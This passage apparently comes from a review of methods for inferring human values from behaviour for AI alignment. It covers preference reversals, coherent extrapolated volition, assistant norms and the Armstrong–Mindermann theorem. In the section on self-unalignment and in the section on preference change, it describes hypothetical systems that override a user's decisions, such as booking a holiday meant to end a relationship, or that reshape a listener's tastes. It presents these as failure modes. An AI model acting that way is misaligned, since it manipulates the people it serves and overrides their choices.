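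3. Split the field into a part that only flows uphill and a part that only circulates, and discard the circulating part.
4. Work out the landscape for which the remaining arrows point uphill. Its height at each point is the buyer's utility.

The third step is needed because no landscape lets someone walk uphill the whole way and end up where she started. Physicists measure this kind of circulation as "curl", and the Helmholtz theorem lets them separate it out for well-behaved fields in three dimensions. Aird and Shovelain had not implemented the procedure and had no precise method for the second step.

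In a comment on the post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggests defining the nearest landscape as the one whose slopes differ least from the original arrows, measured by the squares of the differences. This is easy to calculate for a short list of options. If we treat the counts for the three lunches as the strengths of the preferences, the scores whose differences come closest to them are 2 for A, −0.33 for B and −1.67 for C.

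| Comparison | Strength | Difference in scores | Circulating part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 9 | 2.33 | 6.67 |
| B over C | 8 | 1.33 | 6.67 |
| C over A | 3 | −3.67 | 6.67 |

The same amount, 6.67, circulates through all three comparisons, and discarding it leaves the ranking A, B, C. If the counts are equal, the whole pattern circulates and all three scores are zero. Under this method, that means she is indifferent, whereas the Houtman-Maks filter left three rankings tied.

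The two methods can also produce conflicting rankings. If she chose C over A 20 times, the scores would be 4 for C, −0.33 for B and −3.67 for A. The scoring method would therefore rank B above A, even though she chose A over B all 9 times. The Houtman-Maks filter would keep A above B. Changing preferences "as little as possible" therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides how to measure the change.

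Linda Linsefors, who had thought of a similar model, objects in another comment that it is perfectly valid to want to move in a circle. Someone at home may want to go to the seaside and, after a week there, want to go home. She thinks the circulating part should be removed only if each point on the map represents a whole history instead of a momentary state.

### Values that endorse or reject one another

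Stuart Armstrong, Mindermann's co-author, would settle conflicts between a person's wants by using that person's own opinions about them. His post *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes how an AI could turn one person's contradictory values into a single reward function.

The inputs are statements that the person might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon" and "I want to keep slim". The AI gives each statement a weight from 0 to 100 for how firmly she holds it. It also records, on a scale from −1 to 1, how far the statement endorses or rejects each basic reward and each other statement. In the simplest version, the output is a sum over all statements and rewards:

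reward function = sum of (weight × endorsement × basic reward)

Suppose the bacon statement has a weight of 40 and the slimness statement 60, and each fully endorses its own reward. If eating bacon every day scores 1 for bacon and 0 for slimness, it is worth 40. Never eating it scores the reverse and is worth 60. If eating it only at weekends scores 0.7 for bacon and 0.8 for slimness, it is worth 28 + 48, or 76. The AI would therefore help her eat bacon only at weekends, without discarding either value.

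Rejecting a want is different from wanting the opposite. If she also holds, with a weight of 20, that she doesn't care about being slim, this lowers the figure for slimness from 60 to 40. A weight of 80 would lower it to zero but not below, since a negative figure would mean that she wanted to be fat.

Circles arise when statements reject each other. Armstrong resolves them by taking the statements in every possible order, letting each one adjust those that come after it, and averaging the results. Suppose "enjoy the moment" has a weight of 40, "think of the long term" has a weight of 10, and each fully rejects the other. If enjoyment comes first, it stays at 40 and reduces the long term to zero. If the long term comes first, it stays at 10 and reduces enjoyment to 30. The averages are 35 for enjoyment and 5 for the long term, so the weaker statement keeps half its weight.

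Often a person has no view yet on a question. Someone who has never thought about liposuction might come to oppose it after hearing that "lazy people can cheat by" having it, or approve of it after hearing that "efficient people can optimise by" having it. The AI would predict the person's opinion in many possible futures in which they think about the question without undue influence, and use the average. In those futures, the person could hear philosophical arguments or discover that a belief behind one of their values is false. Armstrong says that defining these futures is a critical problem he has yet to solve.

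Armstrong aims for what he calls an adequate solution rather than an elegant one. By this he means that the outcome is not disastrous by the person's current values, and that each of her strong values has a strong influence unless her other values strongly oppose it. Consistency matters more if she cares about it, since her opinions about how to resolve conflicts can change the procedure. But he warns that the more coherent the result, the greater the risk of losing something important.

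Another of his posts, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, lets the person decide which of her inconsistencies count as errors. The AI starts with the preferences her behaviour reveals and corrects them for bias. Something counts as a bias only if she would call it one at some level of reflection. The data might be her behaviour over the past year, which the AI can no longer influence. Her views about her preferences, or meta-preferences, overrule the preferences themselves, and her views about those views rank higher still.

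He illustrates this with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie when the choice is apple or blueberry. When the waitress tells him there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Most people would not want to choose like that, so their meta-preferences count it as a mistake. A guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy breaks the same rule, since she would have taken a different slice if the largest had not been there. But she would defend her choice on reflection, so the AI should not correct it. A filter that looked only at the pattern of choices would treat the two cases the same way.

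### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal covers all of humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks what goal to give an AI far more intelligent than its makers if they do not trust their own moral views enough to build them in. He proposes that the AI work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. The AI would use detailed knowledge of people's minds, up to a complete readout of the brain.

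Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a Fred who knew more would ask for B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve. Fred says Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count killing Steve as part of what Fred wants.

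The AI assesses each predicted wish in three ways. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now. The AI then looks for coherence, which Yudkowsky defines as strong agreement between many people whose wishes on the matter are neither muddled nor unpredictable, without strong disagreement from others. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a short summary on the forum that grew up around his writing, describes this as finding which desires converge across humanity.

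Yudkowsky argues that it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow, he would have the AI stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have, but not fill the world with cheesecake. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, he thinks the AI should ask a programmer or shut itself down.

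Consistency also matters within each person. Before counting one of Fred's desires, the AI checks whether Fred would want it to count. Consistency matters for the procedure as a whole too, because Yudkowsky wants the AI to find out what procedure people would choose to replace the original one, rather than produce a fixed list of values. The replacement might be a different way of predicting their wishes or no AI at all. He suggests the AI might survey the possible starting procedures and the "self-consistent final dynamics" they lead to, and see whether one is obviously best. Of the proposals described here, this comes closest to filtering complete value systems by self-consistency. He accepts that several final dynamics might pass, each the best by its own standard, and doesn't mind as long as people end up somewhere good to live.

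The proposal was never more than a sketch. In the published version, Yudkowsky says the essay became obsolete within two days after he wrote it. He had decided that his rules for weighing agreement might make the starting procedure too hard to change, and that a large enough agreement should perhaps be sufficient grounds to rewrite it entirely.

### Giving consistent people more weight

Those rules give less weight to people whose preferences are muddled. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might balance a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. This applies only to the question on which someone is muddled, so a person with contradictory views about euthanasia would still count fully on slavery.

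A cruder version could use the economists' scores to give each person one weight for everything. Suppose five housemates vote on whether to keep a window open at night, and each vote is weighted by the share of the voter's past choices that fit a single ranking. Three housemates who each score 0.6 want the window open, for a total of 1.8. The other two have perfect scores and want it shut, for a total of 2, so the window stays shut even though most of the housemates want it open.

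Comparing people in this way requires equally demanding tests. Dean points out that choices from menus with no options in common can't contradict each other, so even a person who chose by tossing a coin would get a perfect score. He describes comparing each score with what random choice would have produced on the same menus. If one of the two housemates with a perfect score earned it on menus that didn't overlap, his consistency is no reason to give his vote more weight than the other housemates' votes.

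## The view that there are no settled preferences to recover

Nearly all the methods so far are meant to recover a stable ranking of options that a person has before anyone observes her. They differ in whether they average out her errors, model them, learn them or filter them. A fifth group of researchers thinks that people often have no such ranking. In their view, people work out many of their preferences only when they have to choose or answer a question, and the framing of the question affects the result. An observer who removed every error would therefore still not find a complete ranking.

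### Bets that people choose but price lower

The best-known evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed people pairs of bets such as this one:

- a safe bet, with a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1;
- a long shot, with a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

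Both bets pay about $3.95 on average. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and priced each one. If choices and prices reflect the same preferences, people should put the higher price on the bet they chose.

In the largest experiment, 173 students imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. In another, 66 students named the highest price they would pay. Another 14 played for real winnings of up to $8, after the experimenter had reminded them of their earlier answers and asked them to reconsider. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) then repeated the study in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people gambled with their own money and the largest loss was $82.75. The table shows how often people put the lower price on the bet they had chosen.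 The casino figures are for bets that pay out more than they cost on average.

| Participants | After choosing the safe bet | After choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary sales | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary purchases | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real money | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino gamblers, real money | 81% | 10% |

The casino gamblers also chose between pairs of bets that lose money on average, one with a high chance of a small loss and the other with a lower chance of a large loss. In 76 per cent of the cases where they chose the bet with the large loss, they would then pay more to get rid of it than to get rid of the other. This counts against the idea that people simply ask too much for any bet they own, because that habit would have made these reversals rarer.

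Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether careless slips could explain the students' answers. Suppose that a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and that he sometimes slips when choosing and sometimes when pricing. Let a and d be the shares of answers in which choice and price agree, and b and c the shares of the two kinds of reversal. Then:

p × (1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

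In the largest experiment, a was 0.085, d was 0.459, b was 0.425 and c was 0.031, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p × (1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half. The other two experiments with students also gave values too high, so slips of this kind cannot be the whole explanation.

People seem to use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. When they price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not by enough. On average, the students' selling prices were $3.56 above what the bets were worth for long shots and 7 cents below for safe bets. When people choose, they can compare the bets feature by feature. Among the students who named buying prices, the size of the possible win affected only prices, and the size of the possible loss affected only choices.

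Some people stood by their answers even after learning what they could lose by them. Lichtenstein and Slovic released the transcript of an interview with a student who always chose the safe bet but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. The experimenter described selling him the long shot for 550 points, swapping it for the safe bet he preferred, and buying that back for 401. She would then be 149 points ahead and could start again. He saw the problem and said he might change something, but he would not have been happier playing the long shot, and he did not want to sell it for 399. Lichtenstein and Slovic report that six of the 11 students interviewed changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this trick, and two refused.

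### Whether the reversals disappear with practice and incentives

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these results as applied to economics. The reversals survived their changes to the method (Collins and James, 2015). In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether tried a market setting with repeated auctions. Reversals appeared in the first round, but Cox and Grether made them less common.

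The most direct challenge to this view is *Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2010), a reanalysis of existing experiments. Where participants had a financial reason to state their true prices, a model with stable preferences and random errors fitted the data as well as any model could. This weakens the case for constructed preferences, at least for simple bets with real stakes. However, if people become consistent only after several rounds in a market, their consistency doesn't show whether they discovered a preference they already had or formed one through practice.

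The original results are also less decisive than they look, because they rule out errors that favour neither bet but not a stable preference combined with a steady bias in pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic themselves wrote that the strategies people use can do an injustice to their "underlying system of values". An observer could therefore keep the idea of settled preferences by trusting choices over prices, but would need a reason to trust choices more.

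### Whether there is a rational agent inside

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) question whether such a reason exists. They argue that economists who correct people's choices for bias picture each person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences are expressed. Psychology offers evidence of the shell, but they see none for the agent.

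A cafeteria customer might pick cake when the cake comes first on the counter and fruit when the fruit does. Economists would ask what she would pick with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, but even that choice could depend on the order of the food. She may already know how both taste and what they do to her health, and may have made no mistake in reasoning. She just wants cake more when she sees it first, and better reasoning would not settle which desire she should follow.

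The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in the economists' defence that they can correct preferences without believing in an inner agent, because they use preferences as evidence of what would make people better off. This works well for the diner who walks to a noodle shop he doesn't know is closed. His walk is poor evidence of what is good for him, and economists can say so without a theory of his inner self. The argument helps less with the cake, because neither choice rests on a false belief. The economist would need other evidence of what is good for the customer, such as her health or what she says afterwards.

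### Preferences and the reasons behind them

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that people construct their preferences, but argues that they do so from reasons and values. A preference only ranks one option above another. Suppose two women prefer the same charity, one because it is honest and the other because it is local. If the charity is caught lying, the first woman will stop giving and the second may not, but an observer who recorded only their preferences could not predict this difference.

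The paper proposes modelling a decision in three stages. A person judges the options by each of her values separately, weighs these judgements against one another as far as she can, and then acts on the resulting ranking. The weighing can leave some options unranked. In one of the paper's examples, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank these options, but this doesn't mean she finds them equally good. If she did, an extra $100 a year for staying would make her prefer to stay, and it probably wouldn't. No utility function can represent this gap in her preferences, because utility functions require complete preferences.

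Defenders of utility functions reply that a rational person has to close these gaps or others will exploit him. Suppose the man has a place in the democracy and accepts a swap for one in the richer country, because he doesn't rank it lower. Someone then offers him his old place back with $1,000 less in savings. He can't rank that against the richer country either, so he accepts, and he is now $1,000 worse off than when he started.

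The paper answers with a rule from other philosophers, which is never to accept an option that you rank below one you have already turned down. The man has given up his old place with his savings intact, so he refuses the same place with $1,000 less. He avoids the loss without ranking the two countries. If this is right, he can be rational without a complete ranking, and therefore without maximising expected utility, which means choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. The rule makes his choices depend on his past, since he could have accepted the worse offer if he had never held the better one.

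The paper adds two other objections to expected utility as a standard. Many utility functions are too complex for anyone to maximise, even with a powerful computer. The theory also covers only how to pursue what people prefer, not whether it is worth pursuing.

### Norms for an assistant

The paper concludes that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role instead of trying to satisfy preferences. It argues that developers already do this to some extent. When raters compare two responses from a language model, they usually judge which is more helpful, harmless or truthful. They are applying a standard for assistants, and may not want either response for themselves.

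The paper suggests norms for a general-purpose assistant based on what people expect of a good human assistant. It should not assume that it knows what the user wants, or that her preferences at work also apply at home. When she faces a choice between options she can't compare, it should inform her and leave the decision to her. Her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and the assistant should let those values change without manipulating them. If she is angry and wants to hurt someone, it should try to dissuade her, and refuse if she asks it to do the harm.

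The paper argues that when a system affects many people, those people should negotiate its norms. The alternative of adding up everyone's preferences requires a common scale and a planner that people would trust with great power. The paper also suggests that people would agree more easily on rules, such as a ban on certain harms, than on a ranking of every outcome.

A reward function can still describe what someone wants within a single task, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because she is usually willing to trade quality against cost there. The paper's objection is to extending that function to the rest of her life.

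Norms also leave much of the original problem unsolved. The paper acknowledges that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, and it treats these as evidence of the user's values. When Alice stops at the doughnut shop, an assistant that follows a norm of putting her values above her immediate requests has to know whether the doughnut is only a request or also reflects her values, and the norm doesn't specify how to find out.

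### When a person's parts disagree

*The self-unalignment problem*, a forum post presenting ideas by the researcher Jan Kulveit, asks what it means to do what someone wants if parts of that person want different things. In its simple model, a person's parts have different goals but share a picture of the world, and a process combines the goals into actions. "What the person wants" could mean what this process produces, what each part wants, or what a better process would produce.

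An example with invented numbers shows why knowing all the parts is not enough. A woman comes home with work unfinished, and three parts of her rate what she might do:

| | Work late | Take a walk | Go to bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Tiredness | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Concern for her health | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Adding the scores favours working late, with 10 points against 9 and 8, but this assumes that a point of ambition is worth as much as a point of tiredness. A majority vote favours bed. A rule that avoids leaving any part with nothing favours the walk. Economists often require only that no other option would be better for one part without being worse for another, and all three options pass that test. So even an observer who could read the whole table would not know what she wants until he chose a rule.

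Kulveit thinks existing proposals for AI implicitly rely on such a rule, and the post gives an example of how each could go wrong. A system could follow the output of the person's own process, which usually means doing what he asks. If he asks for help to be more productive, the system might make him stop caring about friends, family, sport and art, since they take time from work.

Another option is to learn what the parts of a person want and replace the person's way of deciding with a better one. Suppose a man asks for help choosing a holiday with his partner. The system simulates years of his private reflection, concludes that he stays with her only because he fears living alone, and books an unpleasant holiday so that they will break up. It overrules his decision to serve what it takes to be his deeper wishes.

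A system could also learn a model of the whole person, including their internal conflicts, and then give every part of the model more computing power. But some values may be easier to compute than others, and nobody knows which would gain influence as computing power increased. The result could depend more on how the model works than on what the person originally wanted.

The post also discusses several repairs. Armstrong suggests consulting people's preferences about their preferences, but this may only move the disagreement up a level, since more than one combination of wants and higher-level wants could be stable. Letting simulated people deliberate for thousands of years would require an AI that could already be trusted to run the simulation. Another repair is to have the parts of a person bargain with each other. However, the researcher Andrew Critch proved that an efficient compromise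 between parties with different beliefs must gradually favour whichever party predicts events best. A part that cares about something important but understands the world poorly would therefore lose its influence, which the post calls "somewhat cruel". The post describes coherent extrapolated volition as a step in the right direction, but not precise enough to turn into code.

### Choosing for someone without a complete ranking

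An assistant that acts for someone has to rank options, even if that person has no view. When it books a flight, orders dinner or decides which message to show first, it treats one option as better than the rest, and knowing that the user's preferences are incomplete doesn't determine which option it should choose.

Part of the answer is to use whatever ranking the person does have. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points to methods that give each option a range of values or a separate score for each of the person's values. Suppose a traveller cares about price and comfort but has not decided how to weigh them. If one flight is cheaper and more comfortable than another, an assistant can drop the worse one, much as Bernheim and Rangel would, and show her the flights that remain.

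Asking her to decide works less well if questions help to create preferences. An assistant that lists flights by price may lead her to care more about price, and one that asks what she would pay for each flight may get a different ranking from one that asks her to choose. It can reduce this influence by varying the order or asking in more than one way, but it has to present the flights somehow. It also cannot ask her if her connection is cancelled while she is asleep. It then needs a default, such as the cheapest refundable ticket, which it can justify because a refundable ticket keeps her options open. In economics, Sugden has similarly argued for judging policies by the opportunities they give people instead of by how well they satisfy preferences. But keeping options open costs money, and how much of her money the assistant should spend on it also depends on what she wants.

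The sceptics' case is also weaker for some preferences than for others. Few people have a ready-made view about a one-in-three chance of $16, but nearly everyone would prefer to keep both legs, however the question was worded. An assistant could treat a preference as settled if it stays the same across many ways of asking, and be more cautious about the rest.

### Preferences that change through contact with AI

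The problem becomes harder when an assistant influences a person over months or years. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys evidence that acting on a preference can change it. People often come to like an option more after choosing it over another, especially if they had no strong preference before. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing which posts people saw affected the emotions they expressed in their own posts. This is only indirect evidence that software changes what people value, because the experiment measured expressed emotion rather than preferences.

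Suppose a music service can keep playing a woman the jazz she loves, or play her pop until she prefers it. Which option is better for her depends on whether it is judged by her present taste or her later one. If pop fans are easier to please, a service that maximises her eventual satisfaction may have an incentive to change her taste, even if it interprets all her choices correctly.

Kanwal and Tran describe a model by Carroll and colleagues that makes this explicit by letting the AI's actions change the reward function. In this model, inverse reinforcement learning favours the preferences a person had when she demonstrated a task, while training on human feedback favours those she has when she judges the result. Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule under which the AI may act only if the outcome is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function. Doing nothing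 always passes this test, and often little else does, so the rule would make many assistants useless.

Kanwal and Tran would instead set limits on how an AI may change people. They write the process as:

(x, θ, b) at the next step ∼ P(x, θ, b, a, m)

Here x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences, b her beliefs, a the AI's action and m the way it presents information or asks questions. P gives the probabilities of what comes next, given these five things. Her preferences include immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. One constraint limits how much conflict the AI may cause between these kinds of preference over time. Another requires that, at the end, she would not strongly regret the whole course of events.

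That second limit would not protect the jazz lover by itself, because she would also approve of a service that changed her taste thoroughly enough. Kanwal and Tran therefore want further limits on manipulation and on how far an AI may shift people's beliefs and preferences. Someone still has to decide how much change is too much. The paper is a sketch, and they have not tested it on real users. Their model also includes the person's "true experienced well-being", which the AI cannot observe. Even when preferences change, then, the AI would have to estimate something hidden from the imperfect evidence of her behaviour, feedback and language.

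## Whether behaviour alone can separate values from errors

Even if people do have settled values, an observer needs some way to tell those values from errors. Suppose he has the best evidence that behaviour could ever provide, because he knows what a woman would do in every situation she might face. In the notation used earlier, he knows her policy π completely, and he wants to find the planner p and the reward function R that produced it:

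p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann (NeurIPS 2018) call a pair (p, R) compatible with her policy if it satisfies this equation. They proved that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, so her behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

### Any values can explain any behaviour

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π.

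The proof uses a planner, which is any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Let p be the planner that always returns π. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial, and its planner is absurd, but the observer can reject the planner on that ground only if he already has a view about how people plan. He cannot get that view from the woman's behaviour, because all compatible pairs of planner and reward function predict exactly the same behaviour.

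Suppose she always takes a doughnut when the choice is a doughnut or a salad. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of doughnut | Value of salad | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes doughnuts | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever she values most |
| She hates doughnuts | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever she values least |
| She has no values | 0 | 0 | Takes the doughnut, whatever it is worth |

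An observer sees a woman choose a doughnut. If she likes doughnuts, an assistant should bring her some. If she hates them and always picks what she hates, the assistant should keep them away from her. If she is an automaton with no values, nothing the assistant does will make her better or worse off. Watching her for longer won't help the observer decide which explanation is right. When she picks an éclair over a roll at a bakery, he can conclude that she likes éclairs too, that she hates them too and has again picked what she hates, or that she is an automaton that also takes éclairs.

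Other ambiguities in value inference are easier to resolve. Rawat and Rust point out that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour even if the observer assumes that people are rational. Some of these differ only in scale, and the observer can set the scale by assumption, as with the doughnuts and salad in the Boltzmann model. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) proves that setting the scale this way also works for competitive two-player games, as long as the players don't play completely at random and their play distinguishes the features of the reward.

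The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains however many situations the observer sees. An observer can resolve other ambiguities by watching a rational person in more situations. If the café and the library are on the same road, her walk doesn't show which one she is heading for, but it will on a day when she starts between them.

### What a wrong guess can cost

An assistant that acts on the wrong reward function may do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm by regret, in the sense of lost value, and take a bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the assistant follows,

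its largest possible regret ≥ ½ × the largest regret that any policy could have

where both sides consider every possible reward function.

Suppose values run from −1 to 1 and the assistant has to order either a doughnut or a salad for lunch. If it orders the doughnut when the doughnut is worth −1 and the salad 1, it does 2 worse than the best choice, which is the largest possible loss. Ordering the salad is just as bad if the values are reversed. If it tosses a coin, it gets 0 on average in either case instead of 1, so its average loss is 1, half the maximum. No other way of choosing guarantees a smaller average loss.

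Without assumptions about the planner, an assistant that has studied the woman for years can therefore guarantee her no better result than one that tossed a coin on the first day. An assistant that picks a compatible reward function and maximises it can even do worse than the coin, because it commits to one answer. The bound covers only the worst case. It shows that her behaviour cannot rule out the assistant getting lunch wrong, but it does not predict that this will happen.

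### Why choosing the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever they generalise. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue in any way, but most people expect 10 because it follows the simplest rule. This preference for simple explanations is known as Occam's razor, and one might hope it favours a sensible account of the woman at lunch.

To test this hope, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity. They then consider three pairs, which they call degenerate, that extend the explanations in the table to her whole life:

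- a planner that ignores rewards and follows π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.

All three are almost as simple as any explanation could be. The argument goes as follows, with invented numbers:

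1. Take the shortest program that outputs any compatible pair at all, and suppose it is 1,000,000 bits long.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The program now outputs π.
3. Add a few lines that turn π into one of the degenerate pairs, such as "give a reward of 1 if the action matches π, otherwise 0".
4. If these additions take 300 bits, the degenerate pair has a program of at most 1,000,300 bits. No compatible pair has one shorter than 1,000,000, so the degenerate pair is within 300 bits of the simplest.

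Armstrong and Mindermann also show that reversing all of a person's values costs almost nothing. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that first flips the sign of every reward and then plans as p would, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

A sensible explanation of the woman's behaviour is that she loves her children, dislikes pain and sometimes gives in to doughnuts. The mirror-image explanation is that she hates her children, enjoys pain and plans so perversely that she ends up protecting them and avoiding injury. This second explanation predicts everything she does, and its program differs in length from the first by only a couple of minus signs.

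These results assume a programming language that can express such steps briefly. One could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes pages to write, but the designer would already have to know which pair is sensible. Nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language, so this part of the argument rests on the observation that ordinary languages express these steps briefly.

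Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If running time counts as well as length, the planner that ignores rewards still does well, because it runs as fast as the policy. If only the reward function has to be simple, a reward of zero is the simplest. If only the planner has to be simple, few planners are simpler than one that takes the highest immediate reward. A rule that the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a pair that treats the woman as an automaton in half of her life and as a perfect maximiser in the other half could still satisfy it. In a note on Armstrong's shorter version of the argument, an editor cautions that the proof doesn't clearly extend to the techniques that machine learning engineers use to keep models simple, but expects those to fail too.

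### Whether the sensible explanation could also be the shortest

The argument so far shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. Favouring simpler pairs would actively mislead the observer if the sensible pair, the one that fits human judgement about what the woman values and where she goes wrong, were much longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is and give three reasons.

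Their first reason is that the sensible pair must include a lot of detail about human error. For example, seeing an irrelevant number seems to change people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine, and a full account would have to include the size of that difference. They also argue that the sensible pair depends on judgements that vary between people. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour, and none has succeeded.

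The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objects that a sensible pair can be very complex and still be the simplest available, because the woman's behaviour is complex too. The shortest way to generate everything she does may be to write down what she wants and how she plans, and then run the plan. The 1,000,000-bit program would then be the sensible pair. Any degenerate pair has to contain her policy, so its program would include the sensible pair plus the extra 300 bits, and a search for the shortest program would find the sensible pair first.

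He also argues that the reasoning proves too much, because it would imply that simplicity can't guide physicists to the laws of nature. Physicists explain the history of the universe by its initial conditions and its laws. One could instead propose that the universe began empty and that its only law is a list of everything that happens. The description of this theory would be almost as short as the shortest description that generates the same history. The true laws are complex, and physicists haven't finished finding them, but most people still think simplicity is a good guide to them.

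Kokotajlo gives an everyday example of preferring the simpler explanation. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, makes sure that others see him give, and picks ineffective charities. One can believe him and find a separate excuse for each fact, or conclude that he wants people to think he cares. The second explanation is simpler, and many people would accept it for that reason.

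Armstrong replied that this objection does not rule out the mirror image of the sensible pair. Even if the sensible pair is the simplest, reversing both signs gives a pair of about the same length with the opposite values.

Armstrong also defended the conjecture. Given a planner and a reward function, one can calculate how far the person falls short of her own best in every situation. This shortfall is the same everywhere for the degenerate pairs but varies in a complicated way for the sensible pair, so the sensible pair contains information about her biases as well as her behaviour. Armstrong compares the sensible pair to a compressed file that unpacks into two detailed pictures. Such a file has to be larger than one that unpacks into one of those pictures and a blank, unless there is a simple way to work out the second picture from the first. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what Armstrong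 needs to prove, because if the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate her behaviour, the information about bias adds no length. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but said that someone would have to find a simple way to work out her biases from her behaviour, and nobody has.

Kokotajlo is right that the conjecture remains unproved, so simplicity might still lead an observer to most of the sensible pair. But the sign flip doesn't depend on the conjecture, and his answer to it is weaker. He says that if the flip were a real problem, it would undermine simplicity everywhere, since two changes that cancel out can be added to any theory. Such changes are harmless in physics because physicists use the laws and the initial conditions together. An assistant keeps the woman's reward function but replaces her planner, so the two minus signs no longer cancel. The experiment by Shah and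 colleagues exposed this danger.

The theorem limits the difference in length between a pair and its mirror image without showing which is shorter. The two minus signs do not necessarily make the mirror image longer, and so less likely, because a program could just as well record what the woman wants as a list of penalties to be kept low. The observer cannot tell from any measure of length whether a high number means that something is good or bad for her.

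There is also some reason to doubt Kokotajlo's hypothesis itself. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that the simplest account of human behaviour has no utility function. On this theory, people complete patterns learned from their society, much as a language model continues a text, and acting rationally is one of those patterns. The paper claims that this is simpler because it needs only one mechanism, whereas theories of rational choice need a mechanism for maximising utility and a utility function for every context. However, fewer mechanisms may not mean a shorter program, because a full program would also have to describe everything the person has learned. Kokotajlo himself doubts his hypothesis for a similar reason. He expects a mature science of the brain to divide the brain into many parts, and people would then have to argue about which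 parts an AI should serve and which it should improve on.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) questions the conjecture on different grounds, denying that human values are irreducibly complex. If Miriam doesn't want flu and believes that a vaccine prevents it, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated without seeing her at a clinic. A few basic values may therefore generate many others. This would shorten the description of the sensible pair, but it would also shorten the description of her policy, and so of the degenerate pairs. The inference about Miriam also assumes that she pursues her goals sensibly, an assumption that behaviour alone cannot justify.

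### Unlimited data and known biases

Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem in his post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his easy version of the problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. The table therefore includes her answers to any question someone might ask. Even so, Christiano thinks the problem remains wide open.

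Christiano's reason is that engineers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, and a perfectly accurate model of the woman would only reproduce what she does, including her mistakes. To do better than her, an assistant has to treat some of her behaviour as mistaken and keep the rest. The model of her errors determines which is which, so Christiano calls it "the main affair". Predictive accuracy cannot show whether that model is right, and he expects it to be as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour. He also does not think it would help to ask what the brain is built to achieve, because the likeliest principled answer is reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values.

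Christiano grants that simple error models have worked well enough in narrow tasks where people are nearly rational, such as driving across town. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company, where an assistant that could do better than people would be most useful.

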